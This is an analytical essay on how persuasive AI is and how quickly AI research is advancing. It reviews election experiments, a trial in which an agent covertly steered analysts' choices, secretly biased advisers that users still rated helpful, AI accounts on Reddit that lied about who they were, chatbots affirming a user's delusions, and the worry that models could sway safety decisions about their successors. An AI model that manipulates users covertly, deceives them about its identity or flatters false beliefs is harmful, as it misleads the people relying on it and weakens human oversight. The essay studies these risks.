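Chen and colleagues estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per extra vote, compared with $100 for a conventional campaign, but the comparison depends heavily on one assumption. Simon repeats nearly the same figures as evidence that persuasion has become cheap.

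The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advertisement's experimental effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, so an advertisement with a lasting effect of 5 percentage points in the experiment counts for 0.05 points on YouTube. With the median answer, it would count for 0.7 points, and the cost per vote would fall from $100 to about $7. They did not discount the chatbot's effect, although they noticed that people who came from Meta engaged less willingly than paid survey participants.

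Even on the original figures, it is hard to win many votes this way. Prolific, the survey platform where a vote costs $48, has about 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would produce about 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising would produce about 21,000 votes from 42 million viewers, without anyone having to agree to a conversation.

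### The midterms as evidence

Tadepalli concludes, mainly from the midterm results, that persuasion in experiments does not translate into persuasion in the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

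Political advertisements that use AI are a poor test of what the experiments measured. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counts any advertisement that AI tools "generated or enhanced", and had found 164 by early September. A conventional advertisement with one AI-made image and a script written entirely by people would qualify. Viewers also cannot ask an advertisement questions. Simon notes that in a large British experiment, conversations with AI were 41–52% more effective than single static messages, so advertisements lack much of what made AI persuasive there.

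Another problem with the polling argument is that a mid-October poll already includes the opinions of everyone the advertisements had persuaded by then. Beating the polls would therefore be evidence only of late persuasion, and polls can also be wrong because pollsters misjudge who will vote. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) also described Republicans as far more eager users of the technology, so anything else that hurt Republicans in 2026 would look like a failure of AI.

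The same reasoning would lead to the opposite conclusion in Wisconsin, where a chatbot contacted voters on behalf of the liberal candidate and she won easily. Few people would credit the chatbot, since so few voters answered it, and the Republican losses are equally weak evidence against AI's ability to persuade.

Election results make it unlikely that AI advertising gave Republicans an advantage of many points. But if only one voter in several hundred has a long conversation with a chatbot, we can't tell from the results whether it persuades like a champion debater or persuades nobody. Even the highly persuasive chatbot would move the average by only a few hundredths of a point, too little to notice beside a polling error of four points. Tadepalli is therefore right that the impact was small, but the results are little evidence of how persuasive AI is once a conversation begins.

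### Covert influence operations

Foreign governments and their contractors have stronger motives and fewer scruples than most campaigns, so their record helps show how well AI persuasion works outside experiments. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli recounts that the first report covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

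This pattern fits the four-factor account, since the operators generated text easily but had trouble finding an audience. But OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, and successful ones may be harder to detect. The first report also covers older models, and these operations mostly published posts instead of holding conversations.

Tadepalli also mentions that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against US controls on chip exports. He doubts they changed anyone's mind but gives no measurement. Such accounts could have an effect by making a position look more popular than it is, even if their arguments convince no one.

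### The Reddit experiment

The strongest evidence that AI can persuade people outside a laboratory comes from an experiment that its researchers abandoned. A team in Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The other users did not know they were debating an AI. Linch reports that the accounts, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, ranked at the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds.

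OpenAI had earlier placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile, using arguments in the style of the same forum. Linch takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests may understate what AI can do. But OpenAI paid people to rate how good the arguments were, while the Zurich accounts had to change the mind of someone who had posted an opinion. Chen and colleagues note that ratings of persuasiveness rarely correlate with actual persuasion, so the two percentiles are hard to compare.

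The experiment was also a serious breach of research ethics. The users had not consented, and the AI lied to them about subjects where people are vulnerable, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash. Linch calls the experiment unethical and unfair, but argues that this makes it more realistic in one respect, because people who use AI to persuade for illegitimate purposes will not follow ethical rules either.

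This is important evidence about the third factor, the shift per conversation, because an AI two years older than the current ones was highly persuasive to people who were neither paid nor watched by a researcher. It is much less informative about the second factor. People come to r/ChangeMyView to hear opposing arguments, so the AI didn't have to overcome the problem that defeats most campaigns, which is getting people to listen. The AI also lied, so it is impossible to tell how well it would have done honestly.

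### How persuasive AI is overall

Linch gives AI's apparent lack of real-world influence more weight than the experiments, with moderate uncertainty. Mainly for this reason, Linch places AI between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in the broad sense. The experiments push the estimate towards the top of that range. Linch discounts them because the set-ups are contrived and the sums of money small, but also thinks they may not show everything the latest models can do.

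Whether this judgement is right depends partly on what counts as skill. Under Linch's definition, winning attention is part of persuasion, so a chatbot that few people answer is a weak persuader. But human campaigners also struggle to get replies to texts. A fair test would have humans and AI write opening messages for the same campaign and compare how many voters answer each. Without such a test, low engagement does not show that AI is less persuasive than a professional.

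Simon reaches a similar conclusion about impact without ranking AI against humans. He thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit AI for the foreseeable future, whether people use it to fight conspiracy theories or to spread them. The American candidate experiment only partly supports his point about existing views, since likely Trump voters did shift, though by much less than people shifted in their views about psychedelics.

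Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in Science, reports political scientist Brendan Nyhan's point that new communication technologies have repeatedly caused similar alarm, much of it exaggerated. That history is a reason to start out sceptical, although earlier mass media could not answer each person's objections.

Simon's attention bottleneck is strongest when a campaign contacts people who did not ask to hear from it, but many people now start conversations with AI themselves. A June 2026 Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* found that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter do so daily. In Britain, one in five adults reported using AI to find information about the 2026 elections, according to the newsletter Anchor Change. If a provider made its chatbot argue for one candidate to a fifth of all voters, and each moved by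 3.9 pp, the average shift would be about 0.8 pp before any fading. That is at least 60 times the shift the same effect would produce in the texting example. There is no evidence from these elections that a provider did this, and users who noticed might stop trusting the chatbot or leave.

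## How AI influences people who rely on its advice

People come to an AI adviser with a question and want an answer, so it doesn't have to win their attention first, as a campaign's chatbot does with strangers. Reach and engagement, the first two factors in the formula for average shift, are therefore close to 100% among the adviser's users. The fading of persuasive effects also matters less, since many people act on advice soon after getting it.

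### How useful work turns into influence

AI gains this kind of influence by doing useful work. People who see the work succeed start to trust the AI, and then hand over whole tasks instead of asking single questions. A whole task contains many small choices, such as what to measure, which sources to read and which options to show the boss. The AI either makes these choices itself or frames them for the person who does.

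People delegate more to AI in programming than in any other field. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions with AI agents, which use tools such as a code editor to carry out a task over many steps. The agents were working more independently than before, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool use on Anthropic's service for developers. In another study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that people decide what to build and leave the agent to work out how.

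That division can give people less control over the important decisions than it seems to, because in research the "how" can determine the conclusion. An economist who measures poverty by income may reach a different verdict on a welfare programme from one who measures it by spending. When Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026, it warned that AI's habitual analytical choices could shape what society believes about itself.

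### Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that tested whether experts still make such choices themselves. They recruited 50 professional analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advisory service run by a fictional farming cooperative. Its board wanted to know whether to offer the service to all its farms or discontinue it. The service would be worth keeping if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, but the board had not said how to measure productivity.

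The analysts made four decisions about method and then a recommendation. For each of these five choices, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

| Decision | The two options | Analysts who went with the agent |
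|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or by production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in farms that joined and farms that didn't, or a single comparison adjusted for differences between them | 82% |
| Farms covered | Those enrolled, or the full membership | 81% |

Across the four decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option that was, so they would have done so 50% of the time if the agent had no influence. The researchers' main measure was how much more often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The gap was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72%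 of the choices. In the other 28%, the analysts would have made the same choice whichever option the agent favoured, and the agent agreed with them about half the time, which brings the total to 86%.

In 38 cases, an analyst had already taken a side before the agent gave its view. Analysts switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% when it agreed. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), which is sensational but gives many of the detailed figures, describes an analyst who spent over 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent then argued for a different choice at two points, and the analyst accepted its recommendation.

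Experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably protect analysts from the agent's influence, although a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference between groups. Earlier research on other kinds of advice also gives little reason to expect experts to be immune. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which a manipulated listing price swayed the valuations of experienced property agents as much as those of students. Most of the agents denied that the price had influenced them, while the students admitted it.

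### The effect on the final recommendation

The agent's direct influence on the recommendation was much weaker. 54% of analysts recommended offering the service to everyone when the agent favoured that, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the service. The researchers estimate the effect at 17 points (p = 0.069), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear by luck about 7% of the time if the agent's view made no difference. Researchers usually require less than 5%, so the trial did not establish a direct effect.

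An indirect effect is more plausible. Each choice of method could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3–4%. Once the analysts had an estimate, they had little room for judgement. In an additional analysis, the researchers predicted from the four earlier coin flips alone whether an analyst would recommend expansion or discontinuation. They were right 82% of the time, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. They had not planned this analysis and it covered at most 50 people, so the 82% may be partly luck. But the mechanism is simple arithmetic, and it would let an adviser influence a verdict without arguing for it.

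### How much weight the trial can bear

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German summary of the study, reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. It is reasonable to worry that the delay affected a borderline result such as the 17 points, but it could hardly have created a gap of 72 points.

The artificial set-up is a bigger limitation. All the analysts worked on one task with synthetic data about a field that was new to them, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. Their advice would not affect any real farmers. An agricultural economist with a reputation at stake would probably have had stronger views and defended them harder.

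Unlike an ordinary assistant, the agent was also told to take a side. But assistants without such instructions have preferences too. With no assigned side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In the trial, the coin flips pushed different analysts in different directions, so their errors would partly cancel out. In normal use, a model pushes everyone who relies on it the same way, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

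Both options were defensible every time, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the analysts may even have been right to rely on it. Of the 50 who used the agent, three made errors serious enough to invalidate their results, compared with six of the 11 who worked without AI. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. The 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed in skill or other ways, but the gap is large enough that the agent probably helped.

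This kind of help depends on the user still checking the work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, but they finished less.

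### Persuasion or deference

The results fit two explanations. The analysts may have found the agent's arguments convincing, or they may have gone along with it because it seemed competent and the choice didn't seem worth disputing. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't determine which explanation is correct.

Some of the evidence suggests persuasion. When the analysts later explained their choices without access to the conversation, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. But analysts who had simply gone along with the advice might also have repeated its arguments when asked to justify their choices. In 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like deference. The analyst who gave up part of a carefully written plan in one short sentence also seems to have deferred.

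Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent in any explanation. This is limited evidence that they were unaware of its influence, because the survey asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and they could answer that well without saying where their reasons came from. There is stronger evidence in how they rated the recommendation, which 52% considered more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on every decision were also about as confident (71 out of 100) as those who had resisted at least once (73). Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence.

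An experiment could separate the two explanations by having some agents state a preference without giving reasons. If analysts still followed them 86% of the time, the arguments would have made no difference. Another experiment could replace the agent with a human colleague who argues for one side. Without that comparison, the trial gives no evidence that AI is better than people at this kind of influence, because a respected human statistician might do just as well.

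Both explanations count as persuasion in the broad sense, but they depend on different abilities. Winning an argument takes skill at arguing, but an AI with a reputation for good work could influence people through deference even if it were a poor debater.

### Why people argue less with an AI

People's beliefs about AI also make them easier to influence. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant, and others believed they were talking to a chatbot. But a language model wrote the replies in both groups, and it was instructed to argue against the participant's initial position. Any difference between the groups therefore came from what people believed about their partner.

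Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and made fewer statements defending their own view. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they argue with a partner who might give way. Pilot participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had a fixed position. Arguing also strengthens people's views by making them think of reasons for them, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade.

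Three variations support the explanation. When the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, they argued more and its advantage shrank. The same happened when participants aimed to persuade their partner. When people read a message they could not answer, believing an AI had written it gave it no advantage.

In their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a human or an AI, but a 294-word reply within a second is a strong clue. The slowed AI seemed more human to persuadees, so it may have lost some of its effect because they argued back more. Nobody has tested this, but if true, it would weaken the case that the number of claims explains all of AI's lead.

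Some AI models resist persuasion, as users believe, but others give in too easily. When consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a model's suggestions to check them, it defended its original answer harder the more they pushed, according to MIT Sloan. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study in which users repeated the same false statement to seven models. Depending on the model, 0.08% to 12.3% of the replies affirmed it.

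### Advisers with a hidden aim

Anthropic's agent was honest, and none of its options was wrong. An experiment that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published in September 2026 tested what happens when an adviser works against the user. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as choosing a weight-loss drug or dealing with a fight with a close friend. Each problem had one best option and three worse ones. Participants rated the options before and after consulting a neutral AI, an AI with a secret aim of promoting a worse option, or an AI with the same aim and instructions in established influence tactics.

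The secretly biased advisers moved preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Most participants still called them helpful. In the emotional decisions, 86.5% of people rated one of the two biased advisers helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral one. A company that relied on such ratings would have had trouble telling those two advisers apart. The experiment covers manipulation in single conversations, and someone who saw the results of bad advice over several months might stop trusting the source.

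### Emotional attachment

People also rely on chatbots for company, and users who become attached to one may trust its advice for reasons unrelated to the quality of that advice. The best experiment on how attachment develops is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants used it daily for four weeks and sent more than 300,000 messages in total.

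Heavier users ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study also didn't measure whether dependent users were easier to persuade, which matters most here.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small differences in how it defines them could change the figure substantially.

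### Delusions that chatbots reinforce

Detailed individual cases show that a chatbot can help build a false belief over weeks. In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times reconstructed one case from the full transcript. Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT and became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula. He asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him. He gave up the belief after he described the idea to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly wrong.

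*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025), a psychiatric case report, describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis, but she was taking prescription stimulants and had hardly slept, and either could have contributed. The transcripts in such cases show the chatbot encouraging the belief, but not whether the person would have become ill without it.

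Case reports don't show how common the problem is, because journalists and doctors write up the striking cases. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill, because any group of 800 million people includes many with psychosis, and some will mention their symptoms to a chatbot. Estimating the harm would require following similar people who do and don't use chatbots, or at least comparing rates of new illness before and after people start using them.

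The repetition study that Hedrih describes suggests how an AI model could reinforce a delusion. A model that affirms a false statement in 12.3% of its replies would affirm it about six times in 50, and someone who wants to believe the statement may remember those six. But the study tested how models respond to obvious falsehoods and did not involve people with delusions.

In these cases the chatbot mostly amplifies an idea that the user brought to it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) warns of a mild version in research, where a personalised assistant adopts a researcher's perspective and plays down inconvenient evidence. Such amplification can change beliefs a great deal, but whoever runs the AI has little control over the direction of the change, unlike with the hidden instructions in Anthropic's trial.

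### Influence that grows with competence

If people follow an AI because its work is good, every improvement in its research gives them another reason to follow it. This weakens the idea that AI will master persuasion before research. An AI that was better than the best scientists at choosing research projects would be very influential among scientists even if it had never practised persuasion. It would gain this influence at about the same time as the research skill, or slightly later if they needed to see a few successes first.

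AI advice already has some of this influence. The model in Anthropic's trial did not need to be a better researcher than the best humans to settle most of the analysts' choices, and the property agents deferred to a number on a page. People will follow an adequate adviser when they have no strong view of their own. Greater competence widens the range of decisions that people hand over. Analysts already let an agent choose their statistical method, but a laboratory director is unlikely to let one choose the next five years of research until its judgement looks at least as good as the director's own.

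People can become attached to a chatbot because it is good company, even if it is bad at research. They became attached to the models of 2025, which were much weaker researchers than those of late 2026. Emotional influence could therefore reach a high level well before research skill does.

When people use AI to do AI research, its influence on them is especially hard to separate from its research skill. The researchers who decide whether a new model is safe increasingly rely on existing models to analyse the tests. If they defer as the 50 analysts did, an existing model could affect the decision by influencing what they measure, before anyone asks it whether the new model is safe.

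## How good AI has become at research

AI has advanced furthest on problems that people pose and computers can check. In the autumn of 2026, it solved several of the most famous such problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It is less reliable at carrying out a whole project, and even weaker at judging which projects are worth doing.

### Set problems in mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. People chose the problems but gave the model little help in solving them.

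Because of a sign error, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project noted in November that about 45% of the 722 came with proof code that a computer can check. That left roughly 400 for mathematicians to check by reading.

The usual language for such code is Lean. An author writes the theorem and every step of the argument, and a program checks that each step follows from what came before. People still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem and adds no extra assumptions, but they don't have to follow the whole argument to know that it is correct.

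Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 after finding it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, so few people could have followed it. The Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, used further computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version that had appeared on 25 November.

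In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore joint work by an expert and an AI, and it does not show whether Claude could have found the approach alone.

On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. It constructed spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean.

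### Set problems in computer science

Three results in theoretical computer science came within two days of each other in November. The first concerns the permanent, which is computed from a square table of numbers much like the determinant, but without the minus signs. Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that no method can compute it with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. The question, known as VP versus VNP, had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have Lean versions.

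The second result settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices, which are tables of numbers. An OpenAI model proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as about n^2.25. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in school. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), outside researchers re-proved the faster method, which OpenAI had published in October, and a Lean proof covers the exponent itself. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the model did more than prove what experts already believed.

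Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave the clearest account of who did what when they posted a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, another problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. This bears on Altman's Newton example from 2023, which combined having new ideas with choosing which problems to work on. By November 2026 AI clearly had new ideas, but people had picked the problem in every one of these cases, often decades earlier.

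AI did better than the best humans on these problems, because generations of experts had tried them and failed. But that does not make it better at every problem in mathematics. It made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the problems OpenAI gave it in October, and people notice the successes far more than the failures.

### METR's time horizon

AI research also includes engineering, such as writing training code, finding faults and making programs run faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses skill at such work as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. One way to write the curve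 is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the time horizon and k measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent's chance of success is 50%. If h were 27 hours and k were 1, the agent would have an 80% chance on a task that takes a person 6.75 hours and a 20% chance on one that takes 108 hours.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks rather than the odds on each one. When GPT-5 attempted tasks near its horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

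Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026 that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because its old ones could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks, public models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

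Other analysts trust the trend more than the exact numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

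Equal multiples of task length aren't always equally hard to achieve, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of AI's early progress on this measure was easy, but the growth since 2025 took place on longer tasks, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

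The choice of human comparison group matters as much here as in the persuasion experiments. METR's professionals averaged about five years of relevant experience but had no background on the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often be quicker. Beating these professionals is impressive, but they are not the world's best AI researchers.

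### Whole projects inside the companies

Ordinary research work is messier than METR's tasks. The goal may be vague, the code may be old and badly documented, and the person who understands it may be unavailable. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when people grade the work as a whole than when automated tests check it.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published more detailed measurements in November under the subtitle *The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in the TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help completed 46% of research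 tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The September and November claims are compatible because a system can complete some tasks of a few days with human guidance and still fail more than half of the shorter ones without it.

Most employers would want AI to succeed more than 50% of the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal data with forecasts based on METR's data, using the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. Naam puts the forecast for September 2026 at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, which would be about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which would be about nine minutes.

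Two things probably make this gap look larger than it is. Naam's 26.7 hours is projected from general benchmark scores and seems too high, since two months later METR measured only up to 27 hours at the much easier 50% standard. Real work also includes impossible or badly explained tasks, and if these made up more than a fifth of the total, no AI could reach 80% overall. But neither point would raise 12 minutes to a full working day, and OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks is also far below METR's results.

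The research group Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tested six models on its own employees' tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities.

Even so, progress within 2026 was fast. In May, METR (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could not do research in key fields by itself. METR later randomly assigned people either that model or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight working hours to speed up a training script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). This was a pilot with one task, and the goal was to improve a single number, which is the kind of goal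 that suits AI best.

### Whether AI has sped up AI research

If AI were doing a large share of the research, models should be improving faster. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

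Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case relies largely on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, a single score that combines many benchmarks.

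By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment.

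Part of the explanation may be that a large speed-up in researchers' work produces only a small one in overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that models improve through better software ideas and more computing power for training, and that AI researchers directly speed up only the first. Finding those ideas also takes computing power for experiments, so a researcher who works ten times as fast still has to wait for results. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, and the speed-up in software progress is the square root of the speed-up in labour.

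Cotra thinks that overall progress doubles when software progress runs about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. That is equivalent to saying that software normally accounts for between half and two-thirds of progress. The same assumptions give the overall effect of other speed-ups:

| Researchers' work | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.4 times | 1.2–1.3 times |
| 4 times as fast | 2 times | 1.5–1.7 times |
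| 9 times as fast | 3 times | 2.0–2.3 times |

A company could therefore double its researchers' output and see its models improve only 20–30% faster, which would be easy to miss in noisy data. Google DeepMind may be in this position. AI can write most of the code without making researchers many times faster if people still steer or contribute to seven in eight code changes.

In the other direction, METR's estimate that overall progress is twice as fast implies that Anthropic's researchers work many times faster than they would without AI. Cotra suggests about ten times, after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff, when surveyed, estimated about 12 times. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because METR's earlier research found that people answer such surveys unreliably. Under the same model, without the allowance for harder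 ideas, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for overall progress corresponds to a labour speed-up of about 2 to 25 times.

A separate estimate uses the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and AI may well write more lines than a person would for the same job.

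The two companies may also be measuring different things. METR's comparison includes models that Anthropic has not released, and Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hasn't changed. METR's own time horizons are consistent with an unchanged pace. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or every 109 days on an older set of tasks. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so the horizons of public models show no clear acceleration over the year.

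How fast an index rises also depends on the kind of task it includes. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models most easily because computers can check the answers. It did not find faster progress on another coding benchmark, but it had too little early data to rule it out. An index with more tasks that computers can check would rise faster, even if the models' overall research ability had not changed as much.

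Anthropic may also simply be ahead, or Google may have since caught up. On 29 November, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind as saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The evidence favours a real speed-up at Anthropic and a smaller one at Google, but the size of both is very uncertain.

A doubling would not mean that AI can run the research by itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks a doubling brings full automation closer and refutes the view that a shortage of computing power would stop faster researchers from achieving much. But Davidson expects that such a shortage could still slow progress later.

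### Choosing what to work on

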